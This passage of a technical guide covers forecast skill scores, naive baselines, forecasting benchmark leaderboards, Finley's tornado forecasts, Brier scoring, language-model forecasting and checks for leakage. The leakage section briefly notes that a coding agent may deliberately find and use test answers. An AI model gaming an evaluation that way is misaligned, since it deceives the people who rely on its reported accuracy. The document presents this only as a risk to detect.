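A single-valued forecast has identical quantiles, so its CRPS equals its absolute error. A model that gives a sensible range can therefore beat a single-valued reference on CRPS without a better central forecast. *KALEIDO* (2026) reports a system that improved on its single-valued baseline by 7.4% in MASE and 19.3% in CRPS, and attributes the larger CRPS margin to the baseline's lack of a range. For a fair comparison, the naive forecast needs a range too, as it has in the COVID-19 hubs.

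The skill formula fails for the ignorance score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the outcome. Wheatcroft notes that a perfect forecast of a continuous quantity would have infinite density at the outcome, so A_perfect is not finite. He recommends reporting the difference between the forecast's score and the reference forecast's score instead.

### Combining scores over many series

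An average of raw errors depends mostly on the series with the largest scale, so analysts usually average the ratios of the model's error to the reference's. However, the arithmetic mean of these ratios can make each of two forecasts appear worse than the other. If a model halves the reference's error on one series and doubles it on another, the ratios are 0.5 and 2, their mean is 1.25, and the skill is −0.25. If the model and the reference are swapped, the skill is still −0.25, so each forecast appears to be 25% worse than the other. Averaging the skill scores for the two series, 0.5 and −1, gives the same result.

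The geometric mean, the exponential of the average logarithm, avoids this. The ratios 0.5 and 2 cancel to 1, and the skill is 0.

The geometric mean is also less sensitive to denominators close to zero, which arise when a series hardly changes and the naive forecast is almost perfect. Suppose a model halves the reference's error on 99 of 100 series, but on the last one the reference's error is so small that the ratio is 10,000. The arithmetic mean of the ratios is then 100.5, which gives a skill of −99.5, while the geometric mean is 0.55, which gives a skill of 0.45.

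Benchmarks add other safeguards. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) clips each ratio to between 0.01 and 100, replacing anything outside this range with the nearest limit. In the example, this raises the skill slightly, to 0.47. When choosing between ways of forecasting a series, Choudhry and colleagues leave out windows where the baseline's error is exactly zero. *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (2026) takes the arithmetic mean of MASE within each group of similar forecasts, divides it by the same mean for the seasonal naive forecast, and then takes the geometric mean of these ratios over 78 groups. Averaging before dividing makes a single flat series less likely to produce an extreme ratio.

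Clipping reduces but does not remove the influence of very small ratios. Suppose a model matches the reference on 99 of 100 tasks but has almost no error on the other, perhaps because the answer leaked into its inputs. Without clipping, an error of exactly zero on that task would make the geometric mean zero and the skill a perfect 1. With a lower limit of 0.01, the skill is still 4.5%, all of it from one task. It is therefore worth listing the individual ratios, or at least reporting how many tasks the model beats the reference on.

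The geometric mean has a drawback too, because it can hide a very large relative error. In the example above, the skill was 0.45 even though the error on one series was 10,000 times the reference's. This is harmless if the absolute error is tiny, but someone who pays for every megawatt of error should also compare total errors, which give large series more weight.

### Where leading models stand on fev-bench and GIFT-Eval

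Fev-bench has 100 forecasting tasks from 96 datasets. For each task, Shchur and colleagues move the forecast origin through up to 20 test windows, average the model's error over them, and divide by the error of the seasonal naive forecast. To get the skill score, they clip the 100 ratios, take the geometric mean and subtract it from 1. The accompanying software, fev, is available on PyPI and does this calculation automatically.

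If a model crashes on a task, it gets the seasonal naive forecast's error, so its skill on that task is zero. If a model's developers report that they trained it on a task's data, it gets the error of Chronos-Bolt, an older pretrained model, on that task.

The scores below are for October 2026. Most come from *TIMERSI* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), and those for Timestral-209M and t0-gamma come from *Timestral* (Petralia, Gavaudan and colleagues, 2026). SQL, the scaled quantile loss, is the quantile loss divided by the same training-data scale that MASE uses.

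| Forecaster | MASE skill | SQL skill |
|---|---|---|
| TimeRSI | 40.6% | 51.2% |
| Timestral-209M | 39.5% | 50.4% |
| t0-gamma | 38.0% | 49.4% |
| TimesFM-3 | 37.8% | 49.0% |
| Chronos-2 | 35.5% | 47.3% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 26.5% | 38.9% |
| Combination of statistical methods | 16.4% | 20.7% |
| AutoETS | 2.3% | −26.8% |
| Seasonal naive | 0% | 0% |
| Last value | −16.7% | −45.4% |
| Drift | −18.1% | −45.8% |

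TimeRSI uses a coding agent to write task-specific processing around TimesFM-3 and tests each change on past data, so it is not a single model. Timestral-209M and t0-gamma are pretrained models, like TimesFM-3 and the two Chronos models. In November, *Time Flies When You Parallelise* (2026) introduced another pretrained model, ci-proto XL, which has higher skill than Timestral-209M on both measures.

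The choice of measure matters for AutoETS, an automatic form of exponential smoothing, because its central forecasts are slightly better than the seasonal naive forecast's but its quantile forecasts as a whole are much worse.

Skill against other references can also be computed from the table. Timestral-209M's MASE is 60.5% of the seasonal naive forecast's, and the last-value forecast's is 116.7%, so Timestral-209M's skill against the last-value forecast is 1 − 0.605/1.167, or 48%. Its skill against the combination of statistical methods is 28%. Clipping could change these figures slightly.

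GIFT-Eval is a similar benchmark with 97 configurations, each a dataset at a given frequency and forecast length. *t₀* (2026) explains that GIFT-Eval also divides each model's score by that of the seasonal naive forecast and takes the geometric mean, but reports the mean ratio itself. The published "MASE" is thus a relative error, so a value below 1 here means that the model beat the seasonal naive forecast on average. Petralia and colleagues report 0.658 for Timestral-209M, a skill of 34%, and 0.667 for TimesFM-3.

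GIFT-Eval's public leaderboard, however, sorts models by average rank over the configurations, not by a skill score. *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (Sikder and Pillutla, 2026) found that all of the top ten entries in September 2026 selected or combined several forecasters for each series. One entry was 43rd by average rank but 7th by geometric mean. Ranks also depend on which other models are present. In 141 updates, 20 pairs of top-ten entries swapped places although neither entry had been rerun.

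A high average skill score does not guarantee that a model will do well on a particular series. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) divides GIFT-Eval's short-range tasks into eight groups of series with similar structure. In one group, the error of the drift forecast was 19.5% lower than that of the seasonal naive forecast, and the error of the last-value forecast was 12.7% lower. TimesFM-3's skill in that group was 40% against the seasonal naive forecast but only 26% against drift. In *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, Hyndman advises testing on one's own data with a moving forecast origin, partly because public test data increasingly ends up in training sets.

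### How large a margin above zero to require

A skill just above zero is weak evidence that a model is better than its reference. If the two are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the model will have the lower test error half the time. A rule that accepts any positive skill would therefore accept half of such models.

A strong reference makes the skill score more sensitive to small changes in the model's R². The conversion formula multiplies any such change by 1/(1 − R²_reference). This factor is 2 when persistence has an R² of 0.5. At 0.98 it is 50, so a gain of 0.001 in the model's R² adds 0.05 to the skill.

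When R² is close to 1, rounding can change the sign of the skill score. Suppose a paper reports an R² of 0.98 for both its model and persistence. If the exact values are 0.984 for the model and 0.976 for persistence, the skill is 0.33. If they are reversed, it is −0.5. The evaluator should calculate skill from the errors, not from published R² values rounded to two decimals.

A lucky forecast on a single day can have the same effect. If the series with a variance of 100 and a persistence MSE of 2 is tested over 100 days, the squared errors of persistence add up to 200. Suppose half of this comes from one day when the series jumped by 10. A second model copies the last value every day, except that on the day of the jump its forecast happens to be 3 closer. Its squared error that day is 49 instead of 100, so the total falls to 149. The skill is 0.255 and the R² is 0.985, about the same as model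 B's.

The number of forecasts also affects the skill score. Wheatcroft shows that when two equally good forecasters have independent, normally distributed errors, the expected MSE skill of one against the other over N forecasts is 1 − N/(N − 2). This is −0.2 for 12 forecasts, −0.04 for 50 and −0.004 for 500. The average is negative because the reference's error is in the denominator, so an unusually small reference error produces a very low score. Individual scores vary by far more than this bias. With 50 forecasts, about 16% of such models would reach a skill of 0.25 by luck. If a model nearly copies persistence, its errors are not independent of persistence's errors. This usually makes the skill less variable, but large jumps can still determine the score.

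Skill scores are also uncertain on benchmarks with many tasks. *Chronos-2* (2026) reports an SQL skill of 47.3% for its model on fev-bench, with a 95% interval of 42.9% to 52.2%. That interval is far above zero, but if a weaker model's skill of 3% were equally uncertain, that model might have no skill at all.

Comparing two strong models is also difficult. Sikder and Pillutla calculate a benchmark's resolution, the smallest true difference that a 5% significance test would detect 80% of the time. This is about three times the standard error. For neighbouring models in fev-bench's top ten, the resolution is typically a 3.2% difference in error, while the typical gap between the models is 0.8%. By this standard, Timestral-209M's lead of about 6% in quantile loss over Chronos-2 is large enough to detect, but its 2.7% lead over TimesFM-3 is not.

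No fixed margin suits every series. A sensible minimum is the larger of the skill that luck could plausibly produce, estimated with a significance test, and the smallest improvement that would justify the cost of running the model. The evaluator should set both before seeing the test results. Running costs matter because a small improvement can take much more computing. Choudhry and colleagues averaged several forecasts from the same model, which lowered the error of all four models they tested on GIFT-Eval by only 0.5% to 1.0% and took between 2.3 and 9.5 times as much computing as a single forecast. That improvement may be worthwhile for a national power grid, but probably not for a small shop's weekly orders.

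## Judging forecasts of yes-or-no and rare events

For a rare event, a useful forecast can have a lower percentage correct than always predicting that it won't happen. Meteorologists have known this since 1884, when an early attempt to forecast tornadoes started an argument about how to score such forecasts.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

*The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes the tornado forecasts of J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps. From March to May 1884, Finley forecast twice a day whether conditions in each of 18 districts favoured tornadoes. Most forecasts covered the next eight hours. He counted a warning as correct only if a funnel-shaped cloud passed clearly inside the district during the forecast period. He published his results in July, and most of the percentages correct were above 95%.

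Finley did not draw up a two-by-two table of forecasts and outcomes, but his figures give this one:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 hits | 72 false alarms | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 misses | 2,680 correct negatives | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. He objected that Finley had treated "tornado" and "no tornado" as equally difficult forecasts, although tornadoes were very rare. Finley made 95 errors, while always forecasting "no tornado" would have produced 51, so his skill score relative to that baseline is 1 − 95/51, or −0.86.

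Finley's forecasts did contain information. A tornado followed 28% of his warnings but only 0.9% of his "no tornado" forecasts. The climatologist Wladimir Köppen recommended comparing outcomes after each type of forecast in 1893, with an example from Hamburg. Cold weather followed 50% of month-ahead forecasts of "warm" and 54% of month-ahead forecasts of "cold", so those forecasts were nearly worthless. For daily forecasts, the figures were 8% and 95%.

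### Scores that give "never" no credit

Gilbert proposed two new scores in his reply. The philosopher C. S. Peirce published another in November 1884, and the mathematician M. H. Doolittle added more in 1885 and 1888. In the formulas below, a is the number of hits, b false alarms, c misses, d correct negatives and n the total.

Several scores subtract the number of correct forecasts expected by chance. Issuing 100 warnings at random would produce an average of r = (a + b)(a + c)/n hits, which is 100 × 51/2,803, or 1.8. With correct negatives included, it would produce an average of e = 2,655.6 correct forecasts.

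| Score | Formula | Finley | "Never" | "Always" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage correct | 100(a + d)/n | 96.6% | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| Hit rate | a/(a + c) | 0.549 | 0 | 1 |
| False alarm ratio | b/(a + b) | 0.720 | undefined | 0.982 |
| Critical success index (CSI) | a/(a + b + c) | 0.228 | 0 | 0.018 |
| Gilbert | (a − r)/(a + b + c − r) | 0.216 | 0 | 0 |
| Peirce | a/(a + c) − b/(b + d) | 0.523 | 0 | 0 |
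| Heidke | (a + d − e)/(n − e) | 0.355 | 0 | 0 |

Always forecasting "no" produces no hits and no false alarms, so it scores zero on the hit rate, the critical success index (CSI) and the three chance-corrected scores (Gilbert, Peirce and Heidke). A drought model that never issued a warning would also score zero on all of them, however sophisticated it was. Always forecasting "yes" scores zero only on the chance-corrected scores.

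Later authors rediscovered most of these scores and renamed them. The CSI, Gilbert's first proposal, is also called the threat score. Gilbert's second score is called the equitable threat score, and Peirce's score is called the true skill statistic or the Hanssen–Kuipers discriminant. Doolittle derived the Heidke score in 1888, almost 40 years before Heidke, but did not claim that it had "any scientific value". In machine learning, the hit rate is called recall, one minus the false alarm ratio is precision, and the Heidke score is Cohen's kappa. The F1 score, 2a/(2a + b + c), is 0.371 for Finley's forecasts.

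### Why the scores differ so much

All three chance-corrected scores have the same numerator, D = ad − bc, which is 73,384 for Finley. Only the denominators differ:

- Gilbert = D / (D + n(b + c))
- Heidke = D / (D + n(b + c)/2)
- Peirce = D / ((a + c)(b + d))

The first two formulas imply that Heidke = 2 × Gilbert / (1 + Gilbert), so the two scores always rank forecasts in the same order. The Gilbert score of 0.216 and the Heidke score of 0.355 differ only in scale, and requiring a Heidke score of 0.5 is the same as requiring a Gilbert score of one third.

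Peirce's score penalizes Finley's false alarms much less than Gilbert's does. It divides the 72 false alarms by the 2,752 occasions without a tornado, which lowers Finley's score by only 0.026. Gilbert's score adds them to a denominator that is otherwise just the 51 tornadoes minus a small correction for chance. Peirce derived his score by imagining that an infallible forecaster makes some of the forecasts and a random one makes the rest. This mixture would produce Finley's table if the infallible forecaster made 52.3% of the forecasts.

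The scores also differ in how likely a tornado must be for a warning to improve them. Suppose Finley is considering one more warning when the probability of a tornado is q. The warning would add q/51 to his expected hit rate and (1 − q)/2,752 to the expected fraction that Peirce's score subtracts from it. It therefore raises his expected Peirce score when q is above 51/2,803, or 1.8%, which is the base rate. By similar algebra, it raises his expected Gilbert and Heidke scores when q is above about 19%, and his expected percentage correct only when q is above 50%.

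This explains why "never" beat Finley on percentage correct, since only 28% of his warnings came true. The eight-hour forecasts in May were an exception. Finley issued ten warnings, and eight came true. He was right 550 times out of 558, against 544 for "never".

How probable an event must be to justify a warning depends on the stakes. In 1890 a writer named Nichols argued that a probability high enough to justify a tornado warning might not justify an ordinary weather forecast. If acting on a warning costs $1,000 and prevents $5,000 of damage when the event happens, acting is worthwhile at any probability above 20%. The Gilbert and Heidke scores are highest near that threshold here. If acting prevents $50,000 of damage, the threshold falls to 2%, and Peirce's score is a better guide.

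### How to game or misread each score

Peirce's score rises with any warning whose chance of being right exceeds the base rate, so a forecaster can raise it by warning much more often. Suppose a rival to Finley issues 600 warnings and catches 46 of the 51 tornadoes, with 554 false alarms. The rival's Peirce score is 0.70, compared with Finley's 0.52, but 92% of the warnings are false. The rival's Gilbert score is 0.059, compared with Finley's 0.216. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a worked example from an Australian weather research centre, notes that Peirce's score approaches the hit rate when events are rare, because correct negatives then dominate the table.

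False alarms do harm. According to the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*, General William Hazen ended the tornado forecasts in 1887 because he believed they would eventually do more harm than the tornadoes.

The hit rate and the false alarm ratio are each easy to game when used alone. A forecaster who always predicts the event has a perfect hit rate, while one who issues a single, very safe warning can have a false alarm ratio of zero and miss nearly every event. An evaluator should therefore require good scores on both.

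The CSI leaves out correct negatives, so thousands of easy "no" forecasts can't inflate it, but the score then depends on how common the event is. If a forecaster has the same hit rate as Finley and the same share of false alarms among non-events, but the event happens 20% of the time, the CSI rises from 0.23 to 0.50. Peirce's score stays at 0.52, while Gilbert's doubles to 0.43 and Heidke's rises to 0.60. A CSI threshold that is hard to meet for tornadoes may therefore be very easy to meet for rain. For an event that happens half the time, always forecasting "yes" gives a CSI of 0.5.

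CSI and F1 also depend on which outcome the software counts as the event. If "no tornado" is the event, Finley's forecasts have a CSI of 0.966 and an F1 score of 0.983, and never forecasting a tornado gives an F1 score of 0.991. A programmer who labels the common class as positive, perhaps by accident, can report an excellent F1 score for a model that never detects the rare event. The three chance-corrected scores do not change when the labels are swapped.

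### Scoring probabilities

Many models give a probability instead of a yes or no. The Brier score of one such forecast is (f − o)², where f is the probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The average over a test set is the mean squared error of the probabilities, so lower is better. If the event happens on a fraction p of occasions, forecasting the same probability f every time has an average Brier score of

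p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The best constant forecast is therefore the base rate, p, which scores p(1 − p).

Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced the Brier Index in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. It equals 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always says 50% scores 50.

| Event frequency | Brier score of "always 50%" | Brier score of "never" | Brier score of the base rate | Brier Index of the base rate |
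|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 50 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 60 |
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 78 |
| 1.8% (Finley) | 0.25 | 0.0182 | 0.0179 | 87 |

A Brier threshold of 0.02 is useless at Finley's tornado frequency, because always forecasting no tornado and always forecasting the base rate both pass it. Finley's own forecasts, treated as probabilities of 0% and 100%, would fail with a Brier score of 95/2,803, or 0.034.

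The Brier skill score avoids this by using the base-rate forecast as its reference:

Brier skill = 1 − Brier score / (p(1 − p))

Finley's Brier skill is −0.90. If each "tornado" is changed to a forecast of 28% and each "no tornado" to 0.85%, the frequencies with which tornadoes followed those forecasts, the Brier score falls to 0.0153 and the skill rises to 0.14. The changed forecasts contain the same information, so the negative skill came entirely from stating a 28% chance as a certainty. Finley could not have known these exact percentages in advance, so the gain in a new season would probably be a little smaller.

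The skill of 0.14 also equals Doolittle's score from 1885, the squared correlation between forecasts and outcomes. Squaring removes the sign of the correlation, so a forecaster who is wrong every time gets a perfect 1. Nobody should therefore use this score alone to accept a model.

Language models benefit from a similar correction. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of results from the forecasting site Metaculus and elsewhere, reports that recalibrating bots' probabilities improved their Brier score on yes-or-no questions by 0.016.

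The formula above uses the event's frequency in the test period, which no forecaster knows beforehand. H. H. Clayton argued in 1889 for using the frequency in earlier years instead. Murphy agrees that using the test-period frequency understates skill, because forecasters get no credit for recognising an unusual season. The difference is often small. If an event's frequency rises from 5% in the training data to 10% in the test data, constant forecasts of 5% and 10% have Brier scores of 0.0925 and 0.09 on the test data.

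Pooling very different cases can make a trivial predictor look skilful. Suppose half the test cases come from a region where the event happens 2% of the time and half from one where it happens 40% of the time. Always forecasting the pooled base rate of 21% gives a Brier score of 0.166. A model that has only memorised the two regional rates scores 0.130, a Brier skill of 0.22 against the pooled rate. The reference forecast should therefore use a separate base rate for each region, season or type of question.

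Mean absolute error is unsuitable for scoring probabilities. Kučinskas and colleagues show that if an event has a probability below one half, a forecaster minimises the expected absolute error by forecasting 0%. At Finley's frequency, always forecasting 0% gives a mean absolute error of 0.018, while always forecasting the base rate gives 0.036. Training a model on this measure therefore pushes it towards trivial prediction.

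They describe the Brier Index as strictly proper, meaning that forecasters do best by reporting their true beliefs. This is nearly right for a large set of questions, but as a reader of their post pointed out, the index reduces to absolute error for a single question.

**Very small probabilities.** The Brier score hardly distinguishes a forecast of 1% from one of 0.01%. If the event happens, they score 0.980 and 0.9998. The ignorance score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is 4.6 for the first and 9.2 for the second. It is infinite for a forecast of 0%, so a predictor that always says "never" fails if the event happens even once. The skill formula works with the ignorance score here, unlike for continuous quantities, because a perfect forecast of a yes-or-no event scores zero.

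### Language models that forecast world events

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark in which language models give probabilities for future events. Its dataset questions come from time series and ask, for example, whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. Its market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where a crowd has already put a probability on the event. The answers cannot leak into the training data because nobody knows them when the models make their forecasts.

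"Always 50%" is a weak naive forecast for both dataset and market questions. A better one for dataset questions is the base rate for that type of question. For market questions, it is the market price, which is the crowd's current probability. Anyone can copy this price, and the instructions for most entries on the benchmark include a recent one.

Under the benchmark's original rules, if a model did not answer a market question, Karger and colleagues filled in the crowd's forecast, which is the market price. They did this so that nobody could gain an advantage by collecting prices from the websites. For unanswered dataset questions, they filled in 50%. They report that the top models answered every question, but under such a rule a weak model could improve its score by failing to answer market questions. An evaluator therefore also needs to require a minimum share of valid answers.

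Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a forum analysis of 423,396 forecasts, calculated that copying the market price shown to the models would have scored 70.9 on the Brier Index for market questions in August 2026. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price, hardly better than always forecasting 50%. With the price in their instructions they scored 68.1, still less than they would have scored by copying it.

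Many of the more elaborate systems had the same problem. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than the copied price. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found that 442 of 527 sets of forecasts were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. This test used adjusted scores, which are relative to the price on the day the forecasts were due, although Dominus describes it as a comparison with the price the forecasters saw ten days earlier. The later price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084, so the test was stricter than the description suggests.

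Two entries came close to showing an advantage. A system from the company Cassi AI had an index of 76.6, and the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, had 75.6. Each beat the later price in a test without the correction (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Dominus considers these tests fair because other people had already singled out both entries. This argument is good for the superforecasters, a comparison group since 2024, although only 57 of their market questions had been resolved. It is weaker for Cassi, which had attracted attention because of its high score on much the same data.

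The index also depends on how hard the questions are. The superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, yet their published index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August as the pool of questions became harder. A fixed threshold of 78 would have accepted their forecasts in April and rejected them in August.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Kevin Murphy, 2026) tests a naive forecaster that has no language model. It uses the market price for market questions and base rates for dataset questions. Murphy compared it with his own system, BLF, and three others that had led the leaderboard in April, using 400 questions from two dates in late 2025. BLF runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro, searches the web, and keeps updating a written summary of the evidence.

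| Forecaster | Market questions | Dataset questions | Overall Brier Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLF | 83.8 | 62.7 | 73.3 |
| Cassi | 82.0 | 59.6 | 70.8 |
| Grok 4.20 (first date only) | 79.5 | 61.4 | 70.5 |
| Market price and base rates | 81.5 | 58.3 | 69.9 |
| Foresight-32B (second date only) | 81.0 | 57.6 | 69.3 |
| Always 50% | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Only BLF was significantly better overall than the market price and base rates, although all four systems look impressive against "always 50%". BLF's advantage came mainly from the dataset questions. When its results on market questions are converted to Brier scores, its skill is 0.90 against "always 50%" but only 0.23 against the market price, and the gain over the market price was not statistically significant. These market questions were also easier than the ones that Dominus analysed, as copying the market price scored 81.5 on them, compared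 with 70.9 on the Dominus questions.

**Information beyond the price.** A forecaster can be less accurate than the market and still have information that the market price doesn't reflect. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by the forecasting developer Vaticinus Research, tests for such information by predicting outcomes first from the price alone, then from the price and the model's forecast together, and measuring how much the fit improves. A model that copies the price scores zero because its forecast doesn't improve the fit.

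Subtracting each model's Brier score from the market's would not have shown this, because the market's score is the same for every model on a shared set of questions. The subtraction moves the zero point but doesn't change the ranking, so the model that copies the market price most closely can still rank first.

Across 25 rounds of ForecastBench, from July 2024 to May 2026, the standard set of language models improved log-likelihood by about 0.001 on average, with no upward trend. Superforecasters improved it by about 0.09, but that figure comes from one round with 23 people. The language-model result applies mostly to general models with fairly simple instructions. Specialised systems that do their own research added slightly more, though the evidence for this was fragile.

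As of late 2026, the best specialised systems match very good human forecasters. In an earlier comparison on ForecastBench, superforecasters still led the best model, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 (Forecasting Research Institute, *How well can large language models predict the future?*). By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). In Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), a team of ten professional forecasters led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which was far from a significant difference.

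A model can match good human forecasters without beating the market price, especially when the humans have seen the price too. Trading is a more direct test of whether it beats the price, because trading is profitable only if the price is wrong. The Hindustan Times reports that the company FutureSearch bets on the prediction market Kalshi when its AI's forecast differs from the price, and that its portfolio of $100,000 had grown by 6% since June. This suggests that the AI's forecasts contained information the market price did not, although a gain of that size over a few months could also be luck.

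## Checking that a gain over the naive forecast is real

A worthless model can still have a positive skill score. Information about the test period may have leaked into the model, its developers may have tried many versions and reported only the best, or the gain may be due to luck. A significance test only accounts for luck. A leak can produce a gain so large that it is highly significant, so it makes sense to look for leaks first.

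### Leakage from the test period

The basic protection is a rolling forecast origin. The evaluator fits the model to the data up to some date, forecasts the next value, moves the date forward by one step and repeats. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026), a Bank of Russia working paper, describes this as the usual test for macroeconomic models because it imitates how a forecaster would have worked at the time. If refitting a large network at every step takes too much compute, the evaluator can refit it less often, as long as the training data and inputs for each forecast include nothing after that forecast's origin.

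This rule also applies to steps that few people think of as part of the model. Networks usually train on rescaled data, and the code that rescales it, called the scaler, takes its settings from the data. Suppose a share price runs from 50 to 100 in the training period and reaches 200 in the test period, and a network's output can only lie between 0 and 1. If the programmer fits the scaler to the training data, an output of 1 means 100, and the network can't forecast anything higher. Fitting it to the whole series instead makes an output of 1 mean 200, a price nobody could have known in advance. Other models are less sensitive to this choice. For example, ordinary linear regression with an intercept gives the same forecasts under either scaling.

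Smoothing can do much more damage. A centred three-day average replaces each value with the mean of the day before, the day itself and the day after. If an analyst smooths the whole series before splitting it, the latest smoothed input contains a third of the value the model has to forecast. A model that also has the last two raw values can recover the answer exactly by tripling the smoothed value and subtracting those two values. Many methods for decomposing a series into a trend, a season and a remainder have the same fault because they use values on both sides of each point, but an average that uses only past values is a safe input.

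A simple check finds most of these faults. The evaluator deletes all data after one forecast origin, reruns the whole program with the same random seed, and compares the new next-step forecast with the original. If the two differ by more than rounding error, the original forecast used later data. Repeating this at a few origins across the test period is usually enough.

Deleting data by date doesn't catch figures that were published later than their dates suggest. The US unemployment rate for March appears in April, so a program that attaches it to every day in March gives the model the figure weeks early. Sitaula and Opitz describe filling in their monthly series within the reporting period, which may have given their stock-market models figures before they were published. Agencies also revise figures after publication, so Eliseev and Seleznev used the first published values of US inflation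 and growth.

Most leaks are accidents, although a coding agent may also find the test answers and use them deliberately.

### A trial on pure noise

A trial on pure noise can catch leaks that nobody thought to look for. The evaluator replaces the target with a series that is impossible to forecast, runs the complete program and computes the skill score as usual. Skill that keeps appearing over repeated trials then reveals a fault.

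The noise should resemble the real series. If the series has a stable mean, the evaluator can use independent random values and take the mean as the reference forecast. For a price, the evaluator can subtract the average daily change from each real change, draw from the results at random with replacement, and add the draws one after another to the starting price. Persistence is then the best forecast. The evaluator must also use the artificial series to recompute every input derived from the target, such as moving averages.

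A fault such as the centred three-day average can produce a large false gain. When the values are independent, the best forecast from the latest smoothed value alone has a mean squared error a third lower than that of the mean. Its skill score is therefore 0.33, whereas a program without this fault can't average more than 0. A model that also uses the raw values could reach a skill of 1.

A single trial may give a positive score by luck, so running about 100 is better. Their average score should be zero or slightly below, because fitting a model to noise adds some error to its forecasts. The spread of scores also shows how high a score luck can produce. If 3 of 100 noise trials score at least as high as the model does on the real data, the probability of getting such a high score by luck is roughly (3 + 1)/(100 + 1), or 4%. This estimate is too low if the real series has long turbulent periods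 that the noise lacks.

The trial tests the code, so it misses leaks in the data. The early unemployment figure from above would go unnoticed, because it has no connection to an artificial target. The trial would also miss real outcomes that a language model memorised in training.

### Language models and the years in their training data

A language model's training data usually covers the years on which a researcher wants to test it. A rolling forecast origin doesn't solve this, because the model's weights stay the same as the origin moves. Researchers often instruct the model not to use information from after the forecast date. Eliseev and Seleznev designed two fake date tests to check whether models follow this instruction.

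Their first test uses a pair of prompts with the same economic statistics. One prompt gives the real date, such as 15 May 2005, along with the latest interest rate, growth and inflation, and requests a forecast for a year later. The other gives the same statistics but dates them 15 February 2030. Both instruct the model not to use any information from after May 2002 except the statistics in the prompt. A model that obeys has no other information about the economy around either date, so its forecasts should be the same. If they differ, the model is probably using information about what happened after 2002, which is called lookahead bias.

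In the second test, the forbidden period starts at the real forecast date. The model may now use information from its training data about the economy of early 2005, but it has no such background for 2030. A difference between the forecasts can therefore come from lookahead bias or from this extra background, an effect called context bias. Context bias matters even if nothing leaks from the future, because a model trained on years of commentary about 2005 may forecast that year better than it will forecast next year.

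The researchers tested how well three open-weight models, Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, forecast inflation, economic growth and the US central bank's interest rate. They used 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025 and collected 100 forecasts for each prompt. All three models failed both tests on all three variables. In the first test, the p-values were below 0.0001 even after a correction for testing 80 dates.

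The gaps were especially large around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. In November 2008, growth was 0.8%, inflation 3.7% and the interest rate 1%. With the real date, all three models mostly treated these numbers as the start of a recession and gave lower forecasts for all three variables. With the fake date, they put more weight on the risk of rising inflation. Kimi-K2 often cited events from the forbidden period. DeepSeek-V3.1's explanations often looked reasonable and mentioned no such events, so reading a model's explanation cannot replace the test.

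A failed test is strong evidence of a problem but not proof, because a model might react to the date itself. To check this, the researchers moved the forbidden period to after August 2025 and varied the forecast date up to 2035. Some forecasts shifted, and Qwen3's growth forecasts depended on the month, but most shifts were much smaller than the gaps between forecasts made with real and fake dates. Passing the test doesn't rule out a problem either, since forbidden knowledge could affect both forecasts equally.

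Newer models and other prompts need their own tests. The safest approach is to score only forecasts of outcomes from after a model's release. Eliseev and Seleznev prefer the release date to the developer's stated training cutoff, which they consider too vague. This approach leaves little data, because a year after release there are only about four new quarterly growth figures to score.

### Choosing the best of many runs

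Training the same network twice usually gives two different models, because the initial weights are random. Reporting only the best of several runs makes the method look better than it is. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of 30 runs is on average about two standard deviations better than the mean.

Reporting only the best of many runs can make a model that is worse than persistence appear to beat it. Sitaula and Opitz trained an LSTM, a type of neural network for sequences, 30 times to forecast the next day's S&P 500 close. Its RMSE averaged 54.06 index points with a standard deviation of 0.56, worse than the 53.16 of persistence. If the scores were normally distributed, the best of 30 such runs would average about 52.9 and appear to beat persistence. One of their 180 runs of a simpler type of network did beat it, with an RMSE of 52.99, and they rightly did not count this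 as evidence of a gain.

Developers should report the mean and standard deviation of the error over all runs. The mean is the error to expect from a model trained once. If they plan to average the forecasts of several runs, they should score that average instead, as it usually has a lower error. They may also pick one run by its score on validation data, a part of the training period set aside, and then report that run's test score.

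Developers also select between configurations, such as different inputs, network sizes or learning rates. If 20 worthless configurations each have a 5% chance of passing a significance test, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The count of configurations should include attempts the developers abandoned and any changes to the test period, lead time or reference forecast made after seeing the results.

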